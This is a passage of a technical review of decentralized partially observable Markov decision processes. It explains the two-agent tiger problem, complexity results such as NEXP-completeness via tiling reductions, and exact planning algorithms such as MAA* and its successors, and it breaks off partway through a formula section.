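# Coordinating many partially informed agents without a central planner

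## What does it mean to coordinate agents who each see only part of the situation?

Cooperative decision-making under partial information is the problem of getting several decision-makers to act well together when they share a goal but have different information. Each has to choose based on what it has seen itself, and the outcome depends on what all of them do. Artificial intelligence researchers call such a decision-maker an agent, whether it is a robot, a program or a person. Their standard mathematical model of the problem is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

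*A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) begins with robots that clear trash from an office. One robot can carry a small can, but a large can takes two. Each robot knows its own battery level and can inspect nearby cans, though its sensors sometimes misread. Constant radio contact would overload the office network. So a robot next to a full large can has to decide whether to wait for its partner, without knowing if the partner is on the way or has gone to recharge. The same kind of problem arises for routers passing packets to their neighbours, traffic lights reacting to local queues, and battery-powered sensors tracking a moving target.

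The mathematics goes back to the team theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, who from the 1950s studied organisations whose members hold different information, share one payoff and each decide once. Control theorists extended the theory to systems that change over time. According to *Dynamic Team Theory of Stochastic Differential Decision Systems with Decentralized Noisy Information* (2013), Hans Witsenhausen showed that a broad class of these dynamic problems is equivalent to static team problems.

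### One agent, with and without a full view

The simplest case is a single agent that sees everything. A Markov decision process (MDP) models this case with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that sees the state can therefore ignore the past. Its policy, the rule by which it acts, maps states to actions (with one mapping per step if the number of steps is finite), and well-known methods compute the best policy efficiently.

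In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state and receives only an observation whose probability depends on it. Suppose a tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal chance, and an agent that listens hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. One sound from the left raises the probability of "tiger left" from 0.5 to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97, while a left followed by a right brings it back to 0.5. Such a probability distribution over states is called a belief. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation and can then discard the history, because the belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the future. POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs, but the agent can still choose its actions using a single compact quantity.

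### Several agents with different views

A Dec-POMDP keeps the hidden state and adds agents. In the form that Oliehoek and Amato use, it has these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a finite set of states S, with a probability distribution b₀ over the initial state;
- a set of actions for each agent, so that a joint action a consists of one action from every agent;
- a transition function Pr(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the current state s and the joint action;
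- a set of observations for each agent, so that a joint observation o consists of one observation for every agent;
- an observation function Pr(o | a, s′), the probability of that joint observation after joint action a has led to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives one number for the whole team;
- a horizon h, the number of steps over which reward counts.

At every step, all the agents act at once, the team earns its reward, the state changes, and each agent receives its own part of the joint observation. No agent sees what the others did or observed. The agents don't see the reward either. A reward can reveal the state, so a modeller who wants the agents to know the reward has to include it in their observations. Messages also have to be modelled through actions and observations. For example, two agents can communicate if one has an action "mark the blackboard" and the other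 has an observation "mark on the blackboard". The mark has no built-in meaning, so any meaning it acquires comes from the agents' policies.

An agent's local history is everything it has observed and done so far. Its local policy is a rule from local histories to actions, and a joint policy is a set of local policies, one for each agent. Oliehoek and Amato consider only deterministic policies, which is sufficient when the horizon is finite because at least one deterministic joint policy is always optimal. An agent with a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so the policy only has to specify an action for each sequence of observations. With two possible observations and three steps, there are seven such sequences: the empty one, two of length one, and four of length two.

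The value of a joint policy π is the total reward that the team can expect from it:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁) | b₀, π ]

The expectation is over all possible sequences of states and observations. Once every local policy is fixed, one can compute the value by working backwards from the last step. Solving the Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value.

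### Two agents and a tiger

*Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (Nair, Tambe and colleagues, 2003) gives a small example by adding a second agent to the one-agent tiger puzzle. Researchers still test algorithms on the two-agent version, including in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, Jansen and colleagues, 2023). *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) has a variant in which two listening agents have a 75% chance of passing each other their histories.

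In the original there is no such channel. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other, with equal chance. At each step each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays put and each agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger lands behind a random door for the next step, and both agents hear a left or right sound that carries no information. Neither agent notices its partner opening a door, or even the tiger's attack. (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2008), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, admit that a more natural version would end the episode there or let the agents notice.)

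Suppose the horizon is three and both agents listen twice. At the third step, an agent whose two sounds came from the same side opens the door on the other side, and an agent whose sounds disagree listens again. Under the rewards used by Nair and colleagues, the team receives a reward of −2 for each of the first two steps. By the third step, an agent has heard two correct sounds with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, two wrong ones with probability 0.15² = 0.0225, and one of each with probability 0.255. The agents' errors are independent, so the chance of each combination is one agent's probability multiplied by the other's.

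| Joint action at step three | Probability | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.5220 | +20 | +10.44 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 0.3685 | +9 | +3.32 |
| Both listen | 0.0650 | −2 | −0.13 |
| They open different doors | 0.0325 | −100 | −3.25 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 0.0115 | −101 | −1.16 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.0005 | −50 | −0.03 |

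The last step is worth 9.19, so the joint policy is worth 5.19 after subtracting 4 for the listening. This is the best possible value, since Oliehoek and colleagues got 5.1908 from a search guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy.

Listening for all three rounds is worth −6. If only one agent may open a door and the other always listens, the last step is worth 3.72 and the whole policy −0.28, so more than half of the final step's value comes from letting both agents act. But letting both act is risky. If each agent opened a door based only on the latest sound it heard, they would open different doors about a quarter of the time, and the policy would be worth roughly −16.

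The optimal policy also depends on the horizon. With four steps, both agents listen three times and open a door only after three matching sounds, for a value of 4.80. So an agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice opens the door on the right in the three-step problem but keeps listening in the four-step one.

### Why a belief about the tiger is not enough

The tiger problem shows two separate reasons why agents in a group can't each keep a belief about the tiger and act on that, as a lone agent does.

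An agent's best action depends on what its partner does. Suppose an agent at its last step has heard a single sound, from the left, and so believes with probability 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If its partner is about to open the right door, then opening the right door as well is worth 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5, and listening is worth −7.5. If its partner is about to listen, opening the right door is worth −7.5 and listening is worth −2. With the same belief, the agent should open the door in the first case and listen in the second. What the partner is about to do depends on what the partner has heard.

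The other reason is that the belief itself may be wrong unless it takes the partner into account. Over a longer horizon, an agent might collect four left sounds while its partner opens a door after the second. The tiger may then have moved, so the first two sounds are no longer evidence of where it is. The listening agent can't observe that the door was opened. To weigh its own evidence, it needs to know how likely its partner was to have opened a door, which requires knowing the partner's policy.

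Nair and colleagues get around this by having an agent keep probabilities over the state and its partner's history together, which it can do if the partner's policy is fixed and known. In the three-step problem, if an agent has heard left twice, the probability is 0.70 that its partner has also heard left twice, 0.255 that its partner has heard one sound from each side, and 0.04 that its partner has heard right twice. With a partner that follows the policy above, opening the right door is then worth 11.06 and listening is worth 3.72, so the agent should open the door.

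This works only with the partner's policy in hand. The partner's best policy depends in turn on the agent's own, so somebody has to settle the two together. Oliehoek and Amato accordingly treat these enlarged beliefs as tools for the planning stage, for reasoning of the "what if the others acted like this" kind. For an agent in the middle of executing a plan, they know of no general summary that could replace its full local history without some risk of losing value. (Methods exist for merging particular histories safely, but they do not turn a history into something as compact as a belief.)

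### What the agents know between them

Dec-POMDPs differ in how much the agents would know if they pooled their observations. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined a decentralized Markov decision process, or Dec-MDP, as a Dec-POMDP in which the joint observation always determines the state. In a longer paper with the same title, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) stated this condition formally as the existence of a function that maps every joint observation that can occur to the correct state.

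*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) gives an example in which two robots on a grid want to meet as soon as possible. Each knows its own coordinates exactly but cannot see the other, and a move sometimes fails and leaves a robot where it was. The two pairs of coordinates together are the whole state, so this is a Dec-MDP, but neither robot knows where to go to find the other. The tiger problem is not a Dec-MDP, because both agents can mishear and all the sounds taken together may still point to the wrong door. In the worst case, Dec-MDPs are not much easier than Dec-POMDPs.

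If each agent can see the full state on its own, most of the difficulty disappears. The team then faces a multiagent MDP, which one can treat as an ordinary MDP where a single imaginary controller chooses the joint action.

A single puppeteer could also control the team when the agents see only part of the state but share all their observations instantly, with no penalty for communicating. This model is called the multiagent POMDP, or MPOMDP. Every agent can compute the same joint belief, the distribution over states given everything all the agents have done and observed, so the team can plan as one agent would in a POMDP. The state may still be hidden. In the tiger problem, pooling would give each agent four sounds to go on by the third step instead of two, but the agents still could not be certain where the tiger is.

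Oliehoek and Amato point out that an MPOMDP, written as a list of parts, is identical to a Dec-POMDP, with the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards. They differ only in what each agent may base its action on, which the traditional definition leaves out. A description of the task alone therefore does not settle whether a multi-agent problem is decentralized. Oliehoek and Amato fix the definition by splitting the model into one part for the environment and another for the agents' information.

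An MPOMDP team can always ignore the extra information and behave like a Dec-POMDP team, so its best value is at least as high.

### Three meanings of "without a central planner"

The tiger policy had a value of 5.19 because both agents followed the same rule, each could count on the other to do so, and someone had worked the rule out in advance. "Without a central planner" can mean giving up different parts of this arrangement.

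Coordinating without a central planner can mean that there is no controller at run time. Once the agents start acting, nobody collects their observations and tells them what to do. Most work on Dec-POMDPs removes only this run-time controller and still plans centrally. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman write, "We focus on centralized planning for distributed agents". Nair and colleagues likewise have agents that know each other's policies but not each other's observations and actions during execution. This arrangement is usually called central planning, decentralized execution. Goldman and Zilberstein justify it on the grounds that whatever stops cooperating agents from communicating while they work rarely stops them beforehand. For example, Mars rovers with no link between them on the surface can still leave Earth with a common plan.

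A stronger meaning is that there is no central planner before the agents act either. The agents still share a reward, but no single computation with access to the whole model produces their joint policy. They might divide the computation among themselves or, if they have no model, learn by repeatedly acting and observing the results, which is reinforcement learning. In either case, an agent may have to adapt to partners whose policies are still changing.

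In its strongest sense, "without a central planner" means that the agents have no common designer. Different people built them, perhaps for different ends, and no one can assign them a joint policy. If each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. "Optimal joint policy" is then no longer well defined, because what is best for one agent may not be best for another. Theorists instead look for equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. There may be many equilibria and no clear way to choose among them.

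Another approach takes the viewpoint of a single agent among strangers. The agent can crudely treat the others as noise in the environment, but this reduces the value it can achieve and fails when their behaviour changes over time. In an interactive POMDP, the agent instead keeps explicit models of the others. They may also be modelling the agent, including its model of them, and so on without end, so in practice researchers stop at a fixed depth.

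Agents that share a reward still need to agree on their policies. Suppose the two tiger agents were designed separately. One waits for two matching sounds before it opens a door, as above. The other also listens twice, but then acts only on its latest sound. Both receive the same reward for the treasure and the same penalties, yet their joint policy is worth about −6.5, slightly worse than never opening a door.

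Central planning results are useful even when there is no planner, because they give an upper bound on how well any team can do. A team's behaviour is a joint policy however the team arrives at it, so if the model and the reward are right, its value cannot exceed the optimum a planner would find. In the three-step tiger problem, for example, no team can achieve a value above 5.19.

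## Why is this so much harder than planning for one agent?

The most direct way to solve a Dec-POMDP is to list every joint policy, compute the value of each and keep the best. A laptop can do this for the two-agent tiger problem with three steps, but no computer could finish it with five.

A deterministic local policy names an action for each observation sequence, and over h steps there are 1 + |O| + |O|² + … + |O|ʰ⁻¹ such sequences, where |O| is the number of observations the agent can receive at each step. As *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) sets out, the number of policies for one agent is the number of actions, |A|, raised to the power of that sum. Multiplying the agents' counts together gives the number of joint policies. The tiger agents have three actions and two observations each:

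| Horizon | Observation sequences per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 5 | 31 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁹ |
| 6 | 63 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁶⁰ |

Each extra step squares the number of joint policies and then multiplies it by nine. A computer that evaluated a billion of them per second would finish the three-step problem in five milliseconds, the four-step problem in about two and a half days and the five-step problem in twelve trillion years. Extra agents increase the number less. A third agent, for example, multiplies the three-step count by 2,187. In *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013) attribute the failure of methods that search the full space of histories to the doubly exponential growth with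 the horizon.

### How a single agent escapes

Planning for a lone agent is easier because it can choose what to do after one history without considering what it would have done after another. The number of policies can't be the whole explanation, since a lone agent with the same actions and observations has about 10³⁰ policies at horizon six, which is also too many to enumerate.

Suppose the lone agent's tiger also moves behind a random door whenever a door opens. The agent's belief then depends only on the surplus of left sounds over right sounds it has heard since the last opening. Over six steps, 36 combinations of step and surplus can arise. Working backwards from the last step, a planner compares three actions for each combination, using the best values for the following step. It computes 108 values instead of evaluating 10³⁰ policies.

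In most POMDPs, the number of distinct beliefs can grow as fast as the number of histories. Even then, a planner needs very little memory because it can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time.

A team's choices don't separate in this way. Take the last step of the three-step tiger problem, after both agents have listened twice. Each agent has heard one of four sound sequences, which makes sixteen combinations. If the agents pooled their sounds, a planner could pick the best of nine joint actions for each combination separately, making 144 comparisons in all. Without pooling, an agent that has heard left twice must do the same thing whatever its partner has heard. Changing that action affects four of the sixteen combinations, and whether the change helps depends on what the partner does after each of its own four sequences. An exhaustive search therefore has to evaluate pairs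 of complete rules, where a rule gives one agent's action for each of its four sequences. Each agent has 81 possible rules, which makes 6,561 pairs.

### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. They work with yes-or-no questions. For a Dec-POMDP, the question is whether some joint policy has a value of at least K. Finding the best joint policy, along with its value, can't be easier than answering that. The classes that matter here are:

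- P, the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time;
- NP, the problems whose solutions one can guess and then check in polynomial time;
- PSPACE, the problems that need only polynomial memory, however long they take;
- EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time;
- NEXP, the problems whose solutions one can guess and check in exponential time, where the guess itself may be exponentially long.

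Each class contains the ones listed before it. A problem is hard for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and complete if it is also in the class.

An NEXP-complete problem can't have a polynomial-time algorithm, because theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXP and therefore smaller than NEXP. An NP-complete problem might still turn out to have one, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

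Private information makes planning hard even when each agent acts only once. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1982 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that a simple decision problem of this kind is NP-complete with just two decision-makers. When agents act repeatedly, the rules a planner has to fit together also become exponentially long.

### Two agents and a very large grid

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that the finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete for any fixed number of agents greater than one, if the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

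The condition on the horizon is needed to show that the problem belongs to NEXP. A horizon of a billion takes only ten digits to write, but a policy for a billion steps would be far longer than exponential in the length of the problem's description. But the description lists the states one by one, so if the horizon is below their number, every history is short enough for someone to guess a joint policy and write it out in exponential time. With the joint policy fixed, the team behaves like a single agent following a known POMDP policy, and computing the policy's value also takes exponential time. The hardness half of the proof doesn't need the condition, because short-horizon problems are already hard and allowing longer horizons can't make the general problem easier.

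To show hardness, Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling problem already known to be NEXP-complete. It asks whether square tiles of a few types can fill an n × n grid. One list gives the pairs of types that may sit side by side, another gives the pairs that may sit one above the other, and the corner cell must hold tile 0. The difficulty comes from writing n in binary. Thirty-one binary digits can describe a grid with sides of 2³⁰ cells, which has more than 10¹⁸ cells in all, too many for anyone to write out a tiling.

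They turn any tiling problem into a game for two agents:

1. Chance picks two cells of the grid, bit by bit. One agent observes the bits of one position and the other agent observes the bits of the other. For the grid above, this takes 120 steps.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own cell.
3. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling, and −1 if they couldn't. Answers for the same cell must match, answers for neighbouring cells must be compatible, and the corner cell must get tile 0. If the cells are not related in any of these ways, any answers will do.

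The state can't store the two positions, because that would take about 10³⁶ states and the translation would no longer be efficient. It stores only a few running facts, such as whether the positions have been equal so far. Checking whether one coordinate is one more than another also takes hardly any memory. In binary, 3 is 011 and 4 is 100. Read from the right, the pairs of bits are (1,0), (1,0), (0,1). Any two consecutive numbers follow the same pattern of zero or more (1,0) pairs, one (0,1) pair and then identical bits, so the state only has to record which part of the pattern the bits have reached.

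If a valid tiling exists, the agents can agree on it beforehand, answer from it and always receive 0. Conversely, if some joint policy has an expected reward of 0, the agents never fail on any pair of cells they might be given, because no reward is positive. Each agent sees only its own position, so its policy is a table that gives a tile for every cell. The two tables must be the same to satisfy the rule about identical cells, and that table must be a valid tiling to satisfy the other rules. A perfect joint policy therefore exists exactly when a valid tiling does, so a fast algorithm for Dec-POMDPs would also solve the tiling problem quickly.

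The proof requires that neither agent know the other's position. Allen (2015), in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, points out that agents who knew both positions could fake a tiling just by choosing two tiles that suited that pair of cells.

### When the agents jointly see everything

Planning for three or more agents is hard even in a Dec-MDP, where the agents' combined observations determine the state. Bernstein and colleagues showed this in their 2000 paper by adding a third agent to a two-agent problem. The third agent sees the whole state but has only one action and no effect on anything. The combined observations now determine the state, yet the original two agents face the same problem as before. This trick doesn't work with only two agents, and the paper left the two-agent case open.

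The 2002 journal version settled it. Bernstein and colleagues had to redesign the game because neither agent could see the running facts about the two positions, which a Dec-MDP doesn't allow. In the new game, the agents name their tiles first and then repeat their positions bit by bit. As they do, the state is updated to track how the cells are related. Both agents can be allowed to see this information because they can no longer change their tiles.

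The agents might lie about their positions, so the state keeps one randomly chosen bit from each position, and a report that contradicts it incurs a penalty. Each agent can see the bit kept from its partner's position but not the one kept from its own. Any lie therefore risks a penalty, so agents following a joint policy with an expected reward of 0 can't lie. If the bit an agent sees differs from the corresponding bit of its own position, the two cells can't be the same. If the bits match, the cells might be the same, and the proof shows that in all such cases both agents have to answer from a single shared tiling. Neighbouring cells always have some bits in common, so these cases are enough to test every rule about neighbours. The two-agent Dec-MDP is therefore NEXP-complete as well.

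No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Exponential time is enough for a finite-horizon POMDP, but the worst-case Dec-POMDPs take more than that if EXP and NEXP differ, as most theorists believe. Researchers are also very unlikely to find an efficient way to rewrite a Dec-POMDP as an ordinary POMDP and reuse existing POMDP methods.

### Settling for nearly optimal

The tiling game doesn't rule out a fast method for finding nearly optimal policies. On the grid with 2³⁰ cells to a side, two agents whose shared tiling has a single flaw would lose a point with probability about 10⁻³⁶, so their expected reward would be almost 0 even if no valid tiling existed.

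Even when an approximate solution is acceptable, finding a joint policy whose value is guaranteed to be within a fixed error of the best is NEXP-hard in general. *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, 2003) shows this by representing teams of agents as multi-prover interactive proofs. In these proofs, a questioner with limited computing time interrogates two provers who can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. For every problem in NEXP, there is a protocol in which provers with a true claim can always convince the questioner, while provers with a false claim fail at least two thirds of the time, whatever they do. A rough estimate of the provers' best success rate is therefore enough to tell a true claim from a false one, so making that estimate is as hard as solving the problem.

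### When the agents hardly affect each other

Some restrictions make the problem easier. Goldman and Zilberstein studied Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations. In these, each agent has its own part of the state, and the other agent's actions can't change that part or what the agent observes. Only the reward connects the agents, as with the two robots trying to meet on a grid.

In this case an agent needs only its current local state and the time, not its history. Suppose each robot moves on a 10 × 10 grid for 20 steps, and every move either succeeds or leaves it in place. A policy based on histories has to cover about a million sequences of successes and failures, while one based on position and time needs at most 2,000 entries. There are still exponentially many such policies, but each is short enough to write down and check in polynomial time, so the problem drops from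 NEXP-complete to NP-complete.

The complexity drops to P if there is also a single goal and every action costs the same. Each robot then takes the quickest route to the meeting point, as if it were alone. With several possible meeting points, this still works as long as a robot never gains by changing its destination on the way. The planner finds the best pair of routes to each point and picks the point with the best pair. Without the independence, having a goal doesn't help, since Goldman and Zilberstein show that goal-directed Dec-MDPs in general are still NEXP-complete. They leave open whether independence helps when the agents' combined observations don't reveal the whole state.

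Allen and Zilberstein (2009), in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, found that even small departures from independence can bring back the full difficulty. They looked at three kinds of Dec-MDP:

- Each agent has its own reward, and the team's reward is as high as possible when each agent's is. Transitions and observations may still depend on everyone. This is NEXP-complete, so separate rewards alone don't help.
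- The agents are independent except that certain events in one agent's work affect certain actions of another, for example when one has to finish a part before the other can use it. This is NEXP-complete if the number of such links grows in proportion to the number of states, but it falls to NP if the number grows only with the logarithm.
- The agents affect each other only by changing which actions are available. Allen and Zilberstein's example is two people who have nothing to do with each other except that they share a rowboat. If one takes it across the stream, the other can't. This is NEXP-complete too.

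Even the rowboat's absence lets one person infer something about what the other has done. With enough such traces, an agent's history matters again.

Symmetry can also shrink the problem. If agents are interchangeable, all that matters is how many follow each policy. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) uses this to show that, with a fixed horizon and a fixed number of groups of interchangeable agents, the computation needed to solve the problem grows only polynomially with the number of agents. A hundred such agents with 27 local policies each have about 10¹⁴³ joint policies, but fewer than 10²⁷ of these are really different. However, the degree of the polynomial depends on the number of local policies, which still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. For the two agents in the three-step tiger problem, counting this way only reduces the number of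 joint policies from 4,782,969 to 2,392,578.

### Endless problems and opposing teams

With an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether some policy reaches a given value, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Bernstein and colleagues point out that Madani, Hanks and Condon had already proved this for a single agent in a POMDP, which is a special case of a Dec-POMDP, so decentralization isn't the cause. Adding a second agent that sees the state but can't affect anything extends the result to Dec-MDPs. The result is less damaging in practice if later rewards count for less by a constant factor at each step, because a planner can then get arbitrarily close to the best value by planning for a long enough finite horizon, although this may take an enormous amount of computation.

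Competition between teams makes the finite problem harder still. Allen describes a 2008 result by Goldsmith and Mundhenk, who considered two teams of at least two agents each. They asked whether one team has policies that give its members a positive expected reward whatever the other team does. This problem is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, the class of problems that could be solved by guessing and checking in exponential time, given instant answers to questions in NP. Their question allows the other team to hurt itself just to hurt its opponents. Allen asked instead for policies that do well whenever the other team also does well. This problem is equally hard, whatever the size of the teams.

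In the finite-horizon rows of this table, the size of the model limits the horizon:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with goals, without independence | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-MDP where agents only affect each other's available actions | NEXP-complete |
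| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Two competing teams of two or more | Complete for NEXP with an NP oracle |
| POMDP, Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP with an infinite horizon | Undecidable |

### What this says about a particular team

These are all worst-case results about infinite families of problems, but anyone deploying a team of agents has one particular problem to solve, which may be easy. The three-step tiger problem belongs to an NEXP-complete family, but a laptop solves it immediately. Some versions of the tiling game are easy too. If tile 0 may sit next to itself in both directions, the two agents can always answer "tile 0" and receive the maximum reward, however large the grid.

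The theorems rule out any algorithm, including one that learns, that finds the best joint policy for every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. Better methods and faster computers won't change that, but the theorems don't show how often hard cases come up. Allen and Zilberstein stress that high worst-case complexity doesn't imply high average difficulty, and that it is often unclear what an "average" decision problem would be. Specialised methods had already solved interesting cases of both the event-driven problem and the one with changing sets of actions. The difficulty of planning for a particular team is better judged by how long the agents must act on separate information and how many of their actions affect one another.

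A problem's complexity also doesn't indicate how much reward the agents lose by not sharing what they see. Whenever a valid tiling exists, the agents in the tiling game can do as well as a single controller who sees both positions, although finding a policy that achieves this may be extremely hard. The three-step tiger problem is easy to solve, but the agents would do better if they could share what they hear.

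Once a team has a joint policy, estimating its value is usually much easier than finding the best one. With a good simulator, the average reward over 10,000 runs has a standard error of one hundredth of the standard deviation of a single run. It is harder to tell how much better another joint policy could have been. In the tiling game, proving that no joint policy is perfect means proving that no valid tiling exists. Averages can also miss rare failures. Two agents whose tiling has a single flaw would pass as many random trials as anyone could run. Missing the flaw hardly matters when a mistake loses one point, but it could matter a great deal if the mistake were catastrophic.

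## How can the best joint policy be computed, and how far does that go?

Exact planners avoid evaluating every joint policy by proving that groups of them can't contain anything better. One method builds policies backwards from the last step and discards parts that are never worth using. Another builds them forwards and discards beginnings that can't lead to the best result. A third turns the team's problem into a single-agent problem that a planner can solve before the agents act.

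### Building policies backwards

Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein published a dynamic programming algorithm in 2004. Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2005), in *MAA∗*, knew of no other nontrivial exact method at the time. It works with policy trees. A tree has an action at its root and one branch for each observation, and each branch leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. A one-step tree is just an action. The algorithm goes as follows:

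1. List every agent's one-step trees.
2. Discard a tree if some other choice is always at least as good, whatever the state and whichever remaining trees the partners follow. A linear program can check this.
3. Go round the agents again until nothing more drops out, because each discarded tree is one less that the partners have to allow for.
4. Build trees that are one step longer from an action and one surviving tree for each observation, then return to step 2.
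5. At full length, compute the value of each remaining combination from the initial state distribution and keep the best.

If k trees survive, the next round starts with |A| × k^|O| trees, so early discards save a lot of work later.

In the tiger problem, all three actions survive the first round, which makes 27 two-step trees. Nine of these begin by opening the left door. The sound that follows carries no information, so the value of a tree that reacts to it is the average of the values of two trees that ignore it, and one of those two must be at least as good. Pruning can therefore remove six of the nine, along with six of the nine that begin by opening the right door. At most 15 trees remain, so the next round has at most 675 trees to consider instead of 2,187.

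Other bad trees are harder to remove. Suppose each agent listens once and then opens the door the sound came from, which is usually the tiger's. The agents tend to open the same door, and the team's expected reward is −63.2. If one agent switched to the other door, they would mostly open different doors, and the expected reward would fall to −80.3. The bad tree is the best response to a partner that uses it, so the algorithm has to keep it for both agents. Szer and colleagues point out that the method does not use the team's common reward or a known starting distribution.

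Memory usually runs out first. In *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs*, Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2013) tested a later version that does use the starting distribution. It took 2,286 seconds to solve the four-step tiger problem and exceeded two gigabytes of memory at five steps. But it solved 15 steps in 284 seconds on a problem in which two travel agents place customers in hotels. Each travel agent fully observes its own part of the state, and in all but one of its local states a single action is better than all the others, so the algorithm can discard most trees.

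### Searching forwards

Multi-agent A∗, or MAA∗, starts from the first step instead. Szer and colleagues adapted it from A∗, a standard search method for problems such as route planning. It keeps a list of partial joint policies, which say what every agent does for the first t steps and leave the rest open. Each has a score:

score = expected reward over the first t steps + an optimistic estimate of the rest

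The algorithm repeatedly takes the partial policy with the highest score and extends it by one step. The search ends when a complete joint policy has the highest score on the list. This stopping rule is correct only if the estimate is admissible, meaning that it never falls below what the best completion would earn. The true value of every other branch is then at most its score, which is no higher than the value of the policy found.

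One simple admissible estimate comes from assuming that the agents can see the state from step t onwards. In the tiger problem, agents that see the tiger earn at most 20 per step. If one agent opens a door at the first of three steps while the other listens, the team expects −46 from that step and at most 40 from the other two. Policies that start this way are worth at most −6, so a planner that already has the policy worth 5.19 can discard them. Opening different doors at the first step is even worse, so the planner can discard those policies too. This eliminates six of the nine possible joint first moves and 3,188,646 of the 4,782,969 joint policies.

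Classical MAA∗ becomes much harder to run at later steps because it extends a partial policy by choosing an action for every agent after every possible observation sequence, all at once. After t observations there are |A|^(n|O|ᵗ) ways to do this for n agents. In the tiger problem, a node has 9 children at the first step, then 81, 6,561, about 43 million and, at the fifth step, 1.9 × 10¹⁵. Extending a single node at the last step takes nearly as much computation as a brute-force search of the whole problem. Seuken and Zilberstein concluded in 2008 that MAA∗ could at best solve problems one step longer than brute force could. For the four-step tiger problem, Szer and colleagues' program evaluated 944,512,102 pairs of policies over several hours.

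Oliehoek and colleagues found that the search doesn't need to generate most of those children. Their algorithm, GMAA∗-ICE, runs a second search inside each node that generates the children one at a time, from highest score to lowest. The parent stays on the list with the score of its latest child, since no remaining child can score higher. GMAA∗-ICE solved the six-step tiger problem in 46 seconds, not counting the time to compute the estimates.

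### One action at a time

RS-MAA∗, a 2023 algorithm by Koops and colleagues, eliminates the huge branching. Each step down the search tree chooses one agent's action after one observation sequence, so a node has at most |A| children. The three-step tiger problem becomes a series of 14 choices with three options each. The planner fixes both agents' first actions, then what the first agent does after hearing left, then what it does after hearing right, and so on.

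The tree still has one leaf for each joint policy, but it is much deeper. Its depth is the total number of observation sequences over all agents, which grows exponentially with the horizon and reaches 8,190 for twelve steps of the tiger problem. The extra depth lets the planner reject a choice before filling in the others that would go with it. For example, the third step of the tiger problem involves eight choices, and ruling out one action at the first of them removes 2,187 of the 6,561 ways to complete the step.

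The small-step search gives mixed results on its own. *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs* (Koops, 2024) compared it with GMAA∗-ICE using the same estimates. With the estimate that reveals the state, the small-step search reached seven steps on a problem with two Mars rovers, while GMAA∗-ICE reached four. But it took 214 seconds on a small grid problem that GMAA∗-ICE solved in 5. Koops judged the two methods competitive with each other. The large gains of 2023 also depended on a better estimate.

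### Pretending that the agents share their observations once

Instead of revealing the state, RS-MAA∗ supposes that after d steps the agents tell each other everything they have observed so far, and then go back to acting on private information. For a partial policy φ, the resulting upper bound is

Q(φ) = V(φ, d) + Σ Pr(τ) × V∗(τ, h − d)

where V(φ, d) is the expected reward over the first d steps. The sum runs over the joint observation sequences τ that the agents might share, and V∗(τ, h − d) is the most they can earn in the remaining steps from the joint belief that τ gives them, while keeping to any actions φ has already fixed.

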